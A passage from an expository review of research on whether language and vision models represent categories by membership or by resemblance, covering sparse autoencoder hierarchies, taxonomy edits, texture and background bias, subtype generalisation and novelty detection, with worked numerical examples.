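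Even an "animal" latent that was active for every animal could be responding to features that animals have in common, so its activity wouldn't show whether the model represents animals as a kind or only their resemblance to each other.

### Nested and hierarchical designs

Several newer autoencoders are designed to keep general latents active. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, require smaller groups of latents within the full set to rebuild the activation on their own. In the example above, suppose that the smallest group contains only the animal latent. If this latent is inactive for a dog, all of a + d is left unexplained, and the squared error is 2. If it is active, only d is left, and the error is 1. Absorption would make the latent inactive for all 20 dogs, so it would now add 20 to the error.

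Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, report that Matryoshka designs performed best on *SAEBench* when the number of active latents was moderate. Their own work concerns the opposite loss, in which one latent for "fruit" replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose that k children are present at once, each active latent costs λ, and leaving out a child's own details adds α² to the error. Using one latent per child costs λk, while using only the parent costs λ + α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

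λ > α²k ÷ (k − 1)

With three children and α² = 0.25, this happens once λ exceeds 0.375. Sparsity can therefore hide either the general category or its members, depending on the data and the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also intervened on Pythia-160m, a small language model. Adding a parent's direction at layer 6 made the correct parent category more probable, and subtracting it made that category less probable. But adding a child's direction changed the prediction by the same median amount. They conclude that the effect comes from the family of related concepts as a whole, not from a separate parent feature. A direction shared by apples, bananas and "fruit" could represent membership in a category, but resemblance alone would also produce a shared direction.

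Another approach builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small autoencoder to each general latent. Its specific latents can be active only when the general one is, just as nothing can be a corgi without being a dog. Trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations more accurately than a standard autoencoder. It added little computation because each small autoencoder runs only when its general latent is active.

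However, the design guarantees that specific latents depend on general ones, so finding this pattern is not evidence that the language model organises its categories this way. The learned hierarchies also don't always follow the relation "is a kind of". In one example from Muchane and colleagues, a general "marriage" latent contains specific latents for marriage, engagement and divorce. These share a topic, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage.

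*Tree SAE* (2026) adds a condition for calling one latent the parent of another. The parent must still be active whenever the child is, but the vectors of both latents must also point partly towards the child's concept, so that both help to rebuild it. This excludes accidental parents, such as a latent that responds to almost everything and would otherwise count as the parent of almost everything. "Marriage" might still qualify as the parent of "divorce", however, because the two concepts have much in common.

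Similar methods for images face the same incentive. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, point out that the sparsest explanation of a picture of a cat is just "cat", which leaves out that cats are mammals and animals. They therefore describe the picture as a sum of steps down a given hierarchy:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

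The researchers' method searches for a path from the top of the concept hierarchy to the bottom, and it identified the concepts in real images more accurately than existing methods. Its explanations follow that hierarchy because they supplied it.

### When a pit bull becomes a cat

Most of these interventions test only the name of the parent category. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) also tested whether the properties that should change with the category did change, using multiple-choice questions after 976 edits to Llama-2 7B, a language model from 2023. Each edit moved something to a new category of the same general type, such as a pit bull from dogs to cats, without mentioning any properties.

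The researchers compared three methods. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new fact, and ROME makes a targeted change to its weights. The third method puts an instruction in the prompt, such as "Imagine that a pitbull was a kind of cat", without changing the weights. Nineteen people answered the same type of question after a similar instruction.

| Method | New category accepted | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay the same |
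|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| People | – | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Random guessing would get roughly 25% of the properties right. After fine-tuning, the model almost always named the new category but did no better than chance on the properties that should have changed. ROME did better on those properties, even though its edits failed more often. If the 22% of edits that failed left the properties unchanged, then after the successful edits the model got about 51% of those properties right.

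The human results show that most of the questions have a clear answer. The instruction didn't have to alter any stored knowledge, yet Llama-2 7B accepted every new category and still got more than half of the changed properties wrong. Part of the problem was therefore in using a statement of membership, as well as in editing the weights. Llama-2 7B is small and old by current standards, so newer models may well do better with the same instruction.

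Even the properties that did change are not clear evidence of inheritance, because an edit that links "pit bull" to "cat" could make "meows" more probable by association alone. As with the fendle, a control could test for this. It would state only that pit bulls live with cats.

*TAXI* also compares typical and atypical items, but the researchers chose them by how well known they are. The Labrador is the typical dog and the Pekingese the atypical one, although both are ordinary dogs. The typical names occurred about ten times as often in a large collection of text. With ROME, the model got 45% of the changed properties right for the rarer names and 40% for the common ones. This small difference suggests that familiar facts are harder to overwrite, but it isn't evidence about resemblance.

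### Retraining a model on a new taxonomy

In a newer experiment, Sobotka and colleagues changed a whole taxonomy instead of one item at a time. After training models on their invented things, they clustered the activations for the names in OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights, and recovered the complete tree. The same analysis didn't recover the tree before training, so the clustering method hadn't created it. The categories had no names in the text, so a model can group things under a common parent without a word for that parent.

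Training then continued on text that regrouped the same names into different categories. The model gradually stopped extending new properties according to the old groups. It learned the new groups but relied on them less than a model that had never learned the old ones. Even without competing groups, the models lost the original pattern once training no longer included the text that supported it.

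This suggests that reclassifying something a model already knows is harder than teaching it a new category from the start, at least in models of this size. Sobotka and colleagues gave the model many properties and tested the grouping, which it could get right by learning which things are alike. The edits by Powell and colleagues in *TAXI* instead gave the model a category and tested the properties, so it had to infer what something is like from what kind of thing it is.

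## Do image models recognise kinds or appearances?

An image model has to infer what kind of thing something is from what it looks like. Its input is a grid of colours, but its output is often a label such as "bird", which names a kind. A photograph of a penguin shows a black and white body, flippers and perhaps some ice, but not the ancestry that makes the penguin a bird. The model has to learn from examples which of the visible features go with birds.

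Some mistakes are therefore unavoidable. People shown a photograph of the raccoon from Keil's story after its transformation would also call it a skunk, because nothing in the picture reveals what it is. The same mistake by a model wouldn't show that it lacks categories. More useful questions are which visible features a model relies on, and whether a model that recognises a penguin also treats it as a bird.

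### Elephant skin on a cat

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) used software that redraws one picture with the texture of another to give a cat an elephant's skin. They showed the picture to ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, followed by a type of lemur and a black swan. People tend instead to identify the animal or object in such pictures by its shape.

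The same network design learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on a stylised version of ImageNet, presumably because texture no longer reliably indicated the label. So the design itself didn't force the network to rely on texture. But shape is also part of an object's appearance. A flying bat has roughly the outline of a bird, and a swimming penguin can look more like a seal than like most birds.

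Surface features can still mislead newer models. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a test with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture. Picking the odd one out is a different task from naming the cat with elephant skin, so this test can't show whether newer models rely less on texture than ResNet-50 did.

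### Which picture is the odd one out?

The starfish example comes from a larger study by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. To get a model's answer, the researchers calculated the dot product of each pair of image vectors. They treated the two images with the largest dot product as the most similar pair and the third as the odd one out.

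They also collected a new set of human judgments, called Levels, with three types of question. Some compare broadly different things, some compare things within one category, and some test whether people and models notice the boundary between categories. The judgments came from 473 people, according to the study's 2024 preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. The last column below shows how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others. The models' scores show how often their answers matched the majority, before and after the extra training described below.

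| Type of question | Models before | Models after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70% to 94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The worst model was close to chance (33%) on the broad questions. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that models capture fine similarities, such as those between dog breeds, much better than broad relations, such as the one between dogs and fish, but their results support only part of this. Most models were also well below the human figure on questions within a category. DINOv2, one of the better models, fell short by about 8 points on those questions and by only 5 on the broad ones. Models did best on category boundaries, especially models trained to predict labels or to match pictures with their captions, though a model trained to write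 captions scored only 70% on these questions.

A model can score higher than people do because people disagree. If four out of five people choose the starfish, a model that also chooses it always matches the majority, but only four of the five people match the majority of the others. So a score above the human score doesn't mean that a model understands categories better than people do.

### Training on simulated human judgments

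Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to make the models' judgments more like people's. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out answers that 12,340 people had given about pictures of 1,854 objects. Retraining a large model directly on so few pictures would make it overfit to them and forget much of what it had learned.

They therefore made a "teacher" by adding a linear map to an existing model, SigLIP, and fitting the map to the human answers. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet into 500 clusters of similar pictures. They then generated 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and trained other models to copy the teacher's judgments.

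The training used probabilities as well as choices. Leaving out a scaling factor, the probability that the fox and the cat are the most similar pair is

P(fox, cat) = e^(fox · cat) ÷ (e^(fox · cat) + e^(fox · starfish) + e^(cat · starfish))

Suppose the teacher's three dot products are 2, 1 and 0, in the order they appear in the denominator. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the teacher's most likely choice for the odd one out is the starfish. If another model's dot products are 1, 2 and 0, its most likely pair is the fox and the starfish. Training changes that model's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, with a penalty for changing the weights too much.

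After this training, images from the same narrow category tended to be closer together and images from different broad categories further apart. In one model, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background, but they moved towards other animals. The models' uncertainty on the broad questions also became moderately correlated with how long people took to answer.

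The training also improved ordinary classification. When a classifier had only one labelled picture per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and in one case it was 2.7 times as high. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The training also raised accuracy on test pictures that showed different subtypes from those in training.

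### Membership or a better similarity?

Every step of this training compares pictures with each other, and no step specifies that a lizard is an animal. Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that a hierarchy can emerge without explicit training on one. This is true in that they didn't supply a taxonomy, but the human judgments already reflected one. As Nava and Wyart showed with words, pairwise similarities that follow a tree are enough to produce a tree-like arrangement.

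Human similarity judgments don't always follow category membership either. On the odd-one-out measure that Rodriguez and colleagues used, bees are more similar to birds than penguins are. A model that matched these judgments perfectly and identified birds by their similarity to the average bird would rank bees above penguins. So a model could become more human-like on this task and still fail a crossed test.

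The extra training clearly gave the models a more useful measure of similarity, since they learned new categories from fewer examples. It also corrected a large mistake by moving lizards away from fruit, but the lizards' resemblance to other animals could explain that. Penguins and bats would be a better test. If the training moved penguins towards robins and bats towards mice, even when they looked more like other animals in the pictures, it would have taught the models something closer to category membership.

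### From species to broad groups

*The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can name a pictured thing's category at every level of a taxonomy, which odd-one-out tests don't require. A vision-language model has an encoder that turns a picture into vectors, a projector that converts the vectors into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself.

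The researchers created about a million multiple-choice questions from six taxonomies. Two, with six levels each, cover 5,388 animals and 4,271 plants from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. The other four cover 200 bird species, everyday animals, artefacts and food. A typical question shows a plant and asks which of four orders, the groups above families, it belongs to. The wrong answers are the labels that SigLIP scored as most similar to the picture, which makes the questions harder than random options would.

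The main score is the proportion of pictures for which a model answers correctly at every level:

whole-path accuracy = pictures with every level correct ÷ all pictures

This standard is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time at each of six levels, with independent mistakes, would score only 0.9⁶, or 53%. Comparing whole-path accuracy with accuracy at the most specific level, such as species, is therefore useful. A model that picks the right species but the wrong order gives answers that can't both be true.

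| Model | Animals: species | Animals: whole path | Birds: species | Birds: whole path | Artefacts: most specific level | Artefacts: whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41% | 19% | 66% | 44% | 85% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54% | 36% | 75% | 66% | 86% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52% | 32% | 68% | 57% | 84% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 43% | 87% | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| OpenCLIP | 24% | 1% | 80% | 4% | 84% | 9% |
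| BioCLIP 2 | 96% | 42% | 93% | 56% | 55% | 1% |

The first four are vision-language models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results don't show how well the best current models would do. OpenCLIP and BioCLIP 2 instead compare a picture with each possible label and choose the most similar one.

Lucky guesses explain some of the gap between the two scores. Suppose that a model knows a proportion k of the species and guesses among four options for the rest. Its accuracy is then

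k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 75% on bird species. For that score, k is 67%, almost the same as the model's whole-path accuracy of 66%. Its answers about birds may therefore be more consistent than the gap between its species score and whole-path accuracy suggests.

Guessing can't explain every gap. When the wrong options were chosen at random, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 94% of plant species but got every level of the classification right for only 70%. BioCLIP 2 identified 96% of animal species but got at least one broader group wrong for more than half of all the animal pictures. It compares the picture with the labels at each level separately, so its answers at different levels can conflict. The test format may also partly explain its low score, because it was trained on labels that list several levels together, and an order name on its own may be less familiar.

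The artefact results are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues point out that the middle categories in WordNet's hierarchy of artefacts are often vague, and that the photographs tend to contain several objects. Some wrong answers may be reasonable descriptions of another object in the picture. The biological questions have clearer answers, but they also test whether a model knows names such as "Gentianales". A person could recognise that two plants are related without knowing the name of their order.

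### Is the language model the bottleneck?

Tan and colleagues argue that the main problem in open models is the language model's lack of taxonomic knowledge. They first tried different prompts to improve the answers. Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference, and including the complete bird taxonomy in the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's whole-path accuracy on bird pictures from 44% to 33%.

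They then trained a separate linear probe for each level on the model's visual vectors. These probes identified species and whole paths more accurately than the full model did, even when they used vectors from its last layer. The vectors therefore contain enough information for better answers. However, they trained and tested the bird probes on different pictures of the same 200 species. A probe could recognise a species and memorise its taxonomic order, so its success doesn't show that the vectors were already arranged in a hierarchy.

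The researchers also replaced each picture with the name of what it showed. Even then, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right for only 52% of animals, 64% of plants and 64% of birds. This supports their claim that its language model has trouble with taxonomy. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 83%, 88% and 93%.

Probes of the language model's vectors gave nearly perfect paths through the hierarchy from plant names alone. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the hierarchy but can't use it well in its answers. They tested the probes on species that weren't in the training data, so this result is stronger than the one for pictures. But the names may have made the task easier. One of the researchers' examples is *Panthera leo*, the lion, and the first word of that name is the genus. If the plant names had the same form, a probe could get the genus from the name and use the family and order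 it had learned from other species in that genus.

Tan and colleagues also found the right angles described by Park and colleagues in the language model behind Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the model often answered taxonomic questions incorrectly. The contrast was sharper in Gemma-2B, one of the models in which Park's team first reported this geometry. It got the whole path right for only 1% of everyday animals. That version wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it may have struggled with the multiple-choice format, but an instruction-trained version still scored only 17%. The right angles therefore don't guarantee consistent answers.

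### What fine-tuning changed

To test whether missing taxonomic knowledge was the main problem, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plant questions, either with pictures or with only the plants' names. If it was, teaching the model the taxonomy in words should greatly improve its answers about pictures. In both cases, they changed only the language model, not the encoder or projector.

| Training | Whole path from names | Species from pictures | Whole path from pictures |
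|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 42% | 18% |
| With pictures | 85% | 48% | 29% |
| With names only | 88% | 42% | 22% |

Training with pictures raised the score for names by 21 points and the score for pictures by 12. The researchers take this difference as further evidence that the language model is the bottleneck. But the two tasks have different limits, since whole-path accuracy on pictures can't exceed species accuracy. The pattern also didn't hold for birds, where the score for pictures rose slightly more than the score for names.

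Training with names is the more direct test, and it counts against the strong version of their argument. The model learned to give the correct path for 88% of plant names, but its whole-path accuracy on pictures rose by only 4 points. Among the pictures whose species it identified, the proportion with a correct path rose from 42% to 52%, so taxonomic knowledge helped but left most of the problem unsolved.

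One likely reason is that the model often can't name the species and work out the order from that. A question about an order doesn't offer four species to choose from, and without any options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the correct species only 4% of the time. Knowing each species' order doesn't help much when the model can't name the plant, because it then has to judge the order from the plant's appearance.

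Training with pictures helped more, even though the encoder stayed the same. This suggests that the language model wasn't fully using the visual information it received. The language model may therefore be part of the bottleneck, but a lack of taxonomic facts may not be the main problem.

GPT-4o also did better with words than with pictures, giving the correct path for 97% of animals from their names but only 43% from their pictures. Tan and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's language component is probably not the bottleneck, and that they may blame language models too much in their general hypothesis.

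### Training on taxonomic labels

Another approach is to put the taxonomy into the training labels. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 214 million pictures of living things, covering about 952,000 taxonomic groups. The labels included each organism's common name, scientific name and taxonomic groups, from kingdom to species.

The model learns to place a picture close to its own label and far from other labels. The labels for a robin and a penguin both contain "Aves", the class of birds, while the label for a bat contains "Mammalia". Training can therefore move pictures of penguins closer to pictures of robins, even when the two look different. The model learns class membership from the labels but still represents it as similarity.

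There is good evidence that BioCLIP 2 separates identity from appearance within a species. Young and adult animals of one species can look different, as can males and females. As BioCLIP 2 was trained on more data, classifiers using its vectors became better at recognising a species in one life stage or sex after learning it from the other. The vectors also became better at distinguishing the life stages and sexes, so the model hadn't simply discarded these differences.

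Gu and colleagues explain this with directions in the vector space. Differences between species lie mostly in some directions, while differences within a species lie mostly at right angles to them. They measured the overlap as

ρ = squared length within the species directions ÷ total squared length

Suppose the difference between a young bird and an adult is (1, 0, 3), and only the first two numbers distinguish species. Then ρ = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1, so growing up barely changes where the bird lies among the species. In the real model, ρ fell as the training data increased. The researchers also proved that when species are already well separated, the training objective allows differences like the one between young and adult birds to lie at right angles to the species directions.

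Evidence for broader categories is weaker. In BioCLIP 2's vectors, freshwater fish became more distinct from other fish as the training data grew, and Darwin's finches were ordered by beak size, although the training labels included neither habitat nor beak size. Gu and colleagues attribute these patterns to the taxonomic labels, since related species often have similar habits and bodies. But animals can also resemble each other in habitat and beak size, so these patterns don't show that the model distinguishes shared descent from resemblance.

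In a smaller experiment with about 10 million pictures, the researchers removed the broader groups from the labels and kept only scientific names. Performance on a test of fish habitats fell by 1.3%. This suggests that the full hierarchy added little on that test, although the labels still contained some taxonomic information because a scientific name includes the genus.

BioCLIP 2 also identified 77% of the species in a rare-species test without labelled examples from the test, compared with 37% for its predecessor. This "zero-shot" result doesn't show how well the model would classify a species it had never seen. The researchers removed copies of the test pictures from the training data, but they attribute much of the improvement to training on more species and more types of picture.

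Testing the model on unseen species would require keeping whole genera or families out of training, then having the model classify them into broader groups. Sugar gliders, which are marsupials, and flying squirrels, which are rodents, would make a good pair because they look alike. If a model had seen neither, but had seen other marsupials and rodents, it would have to use less obvious features that go with descent to tell them apart. Success on many such pairs would show that its representation of marsupials covers species it wasn't trained on and doesn't rely only on the most obvious resemblance.

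## How does reliance on resemblance affect reliability and generalisation?

Most animals are easier to identify than sugar gliders and flying squirrels, so a model that relies on resemblance can be right most of the time. Its error rate depends on how many of its inputs are atypical members or lookalikes. Judging by membership can also fail, if the taxonomy is wrong or the property in question doesn't follow the taxonomy's categories.

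### The mistakes each method predicts

The table assumes that a model judging by membership has somehow learned which category each item belongs to.

| Case | Judging by resemblance | Judging by membership |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical member, such as a penguin | Likely to miss it | Correct |
| Lookalike, such as a bat | Likely to accept it | Correct |
| Typical member in unusual surroundings, such as a cow on a beach | Wrong if the surroundings count towards the likeness | Correct |
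| Error in the taxonomy, such as whales listed as fish | Depends on the features compared | Wrong |
| Property that doesn't follow the taxonomy | Depends on the features compared | Often wrong |

An error in the taxonomy spreads through inheritance. A model that lists whales as fish will also infer that they have gills and lay eggs, but correcting that one classification would fix all of these mistakes. Mistakes based on resemblance are harder to correct together, because each depends on how a particular animal looks.

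Whether an animal is dangerous to swim with depends more on its habits than on its descent. The whale shark is a shark, but it eats plankton and is no threat to swimmers. Hippos and saltwater crocodiles kill people, though they aren't sharks. A model that labelled animals dangerous only because they were sharks would be wrong about the whale shark and would have no basis for a prediction about hippos. Relying on resemblance would work better if the model compared diet and temperament, but not if it compared shapes, since a whale shark looks like a shark.

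### How a model can score 95%

In this invented example, a model that relies on resemblance sorts pictures into birds and other things. It is much less accurate on atypical birds and lookalikes, but the ordinary test contains few of them.

| Type of picture | Accuracy | Ordinary test: pictures | Ordinary test: correct | Balanced test: pictures | Balanced test: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical birds | 98% | 500 | 490 | 250 | 245 |
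| Unrelated things | 98% | 450 | 441 | 250 | 245 |
| Atypical birds | 44% | 25 | 11 | 250 | 110 |
| Lookalikes | 32% | 25 | 8 | 250 | 80 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 680 |

The score falls from 95% to 68% although the model hasn't changed. A second model that was right 94% of the time on every type of picture would score 94% on both tests. Anyone choosing between them by the ordinary test would pick the first, even though it is much worse on pictures from a penguin colony or a bat cave.

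Reporting accuracy separately for each type would reveal the problem, but 25 lookalikes are too few for a precise figure. With a true accuracy of 32%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

### New breeds of dog

A model may also meet types of dog or boat that were missing from its training data. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) developed a way to test this using existing pictures from ImageNet, which are labelled with narrow categories such as "Dalmatian". They grouped these into broader categories and randomly split the subtypes of each into two sets. They trained models to name the broader category using one set, then tested them on the other. For example, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers, then have to recognise a Dalmatian as a dog.

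The researchers first edited WordNet, because the members of some of its categories don't look much alike. They removed "covering", for instance, which contains both umbrellas and roofs. This makes the test fairer for image models, but it also removes many categories whose members have nothing visible in common. Resemblance should be a fairly good guide to membership in the remaining categories.

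These are the results for ResNet-50. The last column shows its accuracy on new subtypes after the researchers retrained only its output layer on labelled pictures of them.

| Task | Subtypes per category | Seen subtypes | New subtypes | New subtypes after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad categories, such as mammals and appliances | 20 | 92% | 62% | 79% |
| 30 narrower categories, such as fruit and carnivores | 8 | 89% | 51% | 78% |
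| 17 categories of living things | 4 | 92% | 58% | 86% |
| 26 categories of non-living things | 4 | 88% | 42% | 77% |

People did much better at a version of the task with only two categories. They saw example pictures from two unnamed groups, then sorted pictures of new subtypes into those groups with only a small loss of accuracy. The best model was more accurate than people on seen subtypes but less accurate on new ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since most people who see poodles and terriers will realise that the group is dogs, and they have probably seen other breeds before.

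Retraining the output layer helped a lot, so the earlier layers had already learned features useful for the new subtypes. But the output layer was retrained on labelled examples of those subtypes, so this doesn't show that the network already represented them as members of the right category.

Models also did considerably worse when Santurkar and colleagues tested them on subtypes that were in the same category but more distantly related to the training subtypes. This is what we would expect if models rely on resemblance. It would be more direct evidence if the misclassified pictures looked more like the category the model chose than their own, but the overall scores don't show whether they did.

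Training on stylised pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues used to make models rely more on shape than texture, didn't help here. It lowered the accuracy of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on new types of living thing from 58% to 44%, and accuracy on seen types also fell. Shape is a surface cue too, so relying on it instead of texture doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to representing the category.

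### Newer networks and misplaced confidence

Newer network designs still have this problem when trained in the same way. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tested five designs, including a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a network from 2022. On the 17 categories of living things, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 89% on seen subtypes to 57% on new ones, almost the same as ResNet-50's in 2020. On most of the datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points.

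The models' confidence, meaning the probability that they gave to their chosen answer, fell by much less. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Accuracy: seen | Accuracy: new | Confidence: seen | Confidence: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ImageNet categories | 91% | 61% | 93% | 82% |
| 17 categories of living things | 89% | 57% | 93% | 84% |
| 26 categories of non-living things | 84% | 45% | 88% | 72% |
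| 25 orders from iNaturalist | 76% | 64% | 87% | 83% |

Damaged pictures lowered confidence more than new subtypes did. The researchers added blur, noise and other corruptions to pictures of seen subtypes until accuracy had fallen by as much as it did for new subtypes. ResNet-50's confidence then fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for clear pictures of new subtypes.

Accuracy dropped least on iNaturalist, where the training data included well over a hundred species in an average order. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Su and colleagues kept the number of training pictures per category the same and raised the number of subtypes from one to four. The gap between new and seen subtypes in calibration error, the typical distance between confidence and accuracy, fell from 31 points to 23.

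According to Osherson's similarity-coverage model, varied examples help because they make any new member of a category more likely to resemble a known one. They would help a network that only compared pictures with its training examples, but they would also help one that used them to work out what all the members had in common. The benefit of variety therefore doesn't show which of these a network is doing.

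The way a network classifies may also affect how well it generalises. A generative classifier learns what pictures of each category look like and picks the category under which a new picture is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that, among models with the same accuracy on seen subtypes, generative classifiers were more accurate on new ones. The advantage was much larger for the 30 mixed categories than for the 17 categories of living things.

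### Cows on beaches

A model can fail to recognise a typical animal when the background is unusual. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial system that correctly labelled a cow in a pasture but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for cows on a beach.

The researchers measured the effect with camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. They trained a network on pictures from 10 places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those places on other days and on pictures from nine new places in the same region. The species were largely the same at the old and new places.

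| Input | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the images to boxes that cut out most of the background halved the error at new places, but the error there was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones. The background therefore explains only part of the problem. The boxes still contain a little scenery, and the places also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle.

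*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) calls generalising to new places a persistent difficulty for camera traps, although newer image models that learn from large unlabelled collections transfer well to other tasks. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that tests on new places don't match what ecologists mostly need, and instead studies how well models perform over a long deployment.

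CLIP, a widely used model that learned to match pictures with their captions, has the same weakness. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a test on pictures of birds against water or land. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. The pictures combine cut-out birds with separate backgrounds, so differences in the birds shouldn't explain the gap.

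Natural photographs are harder to interpret. The CounterAnimal dataset contains 45 types of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP does significantly worse when the surroundings are uncommon, which *SwordBench* (2026) cites as evidence that it relies partly on the background. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap remained after replacing the background with grey and cropping to the animal. The animals in the two sets of pictures must therefore differ in some other way, such as pose or visibility.

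Models that combine vision with a large language model also make mistakes of this kind. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested 18 of them on objects that appeared in unexpected places and objects that were missing from expected ones. The models did significantly worse in both situations, overlooking objects that were there and reporting ones that weren't.

### When the surroundings are useful evidence

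Using the surroundings sometimes helps. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compared how well two models named an object with and without the rest of the scene. LLaVA was right 62% of the time with the scene and 71% without it, while InternVL was right 91% of the time with the scene and 76% without it. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that the scene helped models name objects that fitted it and distracted them from objects that didn't.

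A small calculation shows how the same evidence can help or mislead. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to come from a cow as from a seal, but the training pictures of beaches show 20 seals for every cow. The odds of a cow are then

4 × (1 ÷ 20) = 0.2

or one to five, so "seal" is the better guess. On a beach where a farmer grazes as many cows as there are seals, the odds become 4 to 1 and the better guess is "cow". A model that learned from the first beach would be wrong on the second, even if it had combined its evidence perfectly.

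Such a model could still represent cows as a kind of animal while using outdated expectations to decide whether the shape was a cow. Failure in new surroundings is therefore good evidence that a model relies on surroundings, but weaker evidence about how it represents categories.

### Things that belong to no known category

Sometimes none of a model's categories is correct, as when a classifier that has learned only dogs, birds and cars is given a picture of a frog. Ideally, it would identify the frog as something new. A common method treats the picture as new if the output layer's highest score for any known category is low.

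The familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, is that this method works mainly by registering the absence of familiar features rather than by detecting anything new about the frog. In this invented example, a network has one feature for each known category, and a category's score is four times the value of its feature. An input counts as new if its highest score is below 2.

| Picture | Fur (dog) | Beak (bird) | Wheels (car) | Highest score | Treated as new? |
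|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Frog | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Dog mostly hidden by a fence | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes, wrongly |
| Frog next to a dog | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | No, wrongly |
| Platypus | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.6 | No, wrongly |

Nothing in this network responds to moist skin or webbed feet. The frog and the hidden dog get the same score because both lack familiar features. The network treats the platypus as familiar because each of its features occurs in a known category.

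The researchers who proposed the hypothesis tested it in several ways. In a network that had learned six categories, pictures of known things strongly activated about 10 features on average, compared with about six for new things. In another network, they blurred the main object in each picture to find which features depended on it. Weaker activity in those features explained most of the drop in the network's highest score for new objects.

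They also tested two predictions, measuring detection as the probability that a new object gets a higher novelty score than a known one, where 0.5 is guessing. If the score depends on missing features, hiding a known object should make it seem new and so lower detection. Blurring the known objects did lower it, from 0.67 to 0.54. Training on more categories should improve detection, because the network learns more features that a new object can lack. Adding 80 categories to the original 10 raised detection from 0.76 to 0.89, though new objects still activated fewer features than known ones.

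These results support the hypothesis for the networks in the study, most of which were fairly small. The blurring test is not decisive, because a detector that responded to anything unusual might also react to blur. A more direct test would add a distinctive new feature to a familiar object without covering any of its usual features. If the hypothesis is right, the novelty score should barely change.

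Other studies fit the hypothesis but test it less directly. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) had already found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known categories were generally better at detecting unknown ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that detectors respond more to a change in appearance than to a new category. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich didn't change the model's prediction, but it lowered the picture's ranking on two detectors' scores by almost 40%. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which models confidently mistake new categories for similar ones they have learned, as with the platypus.

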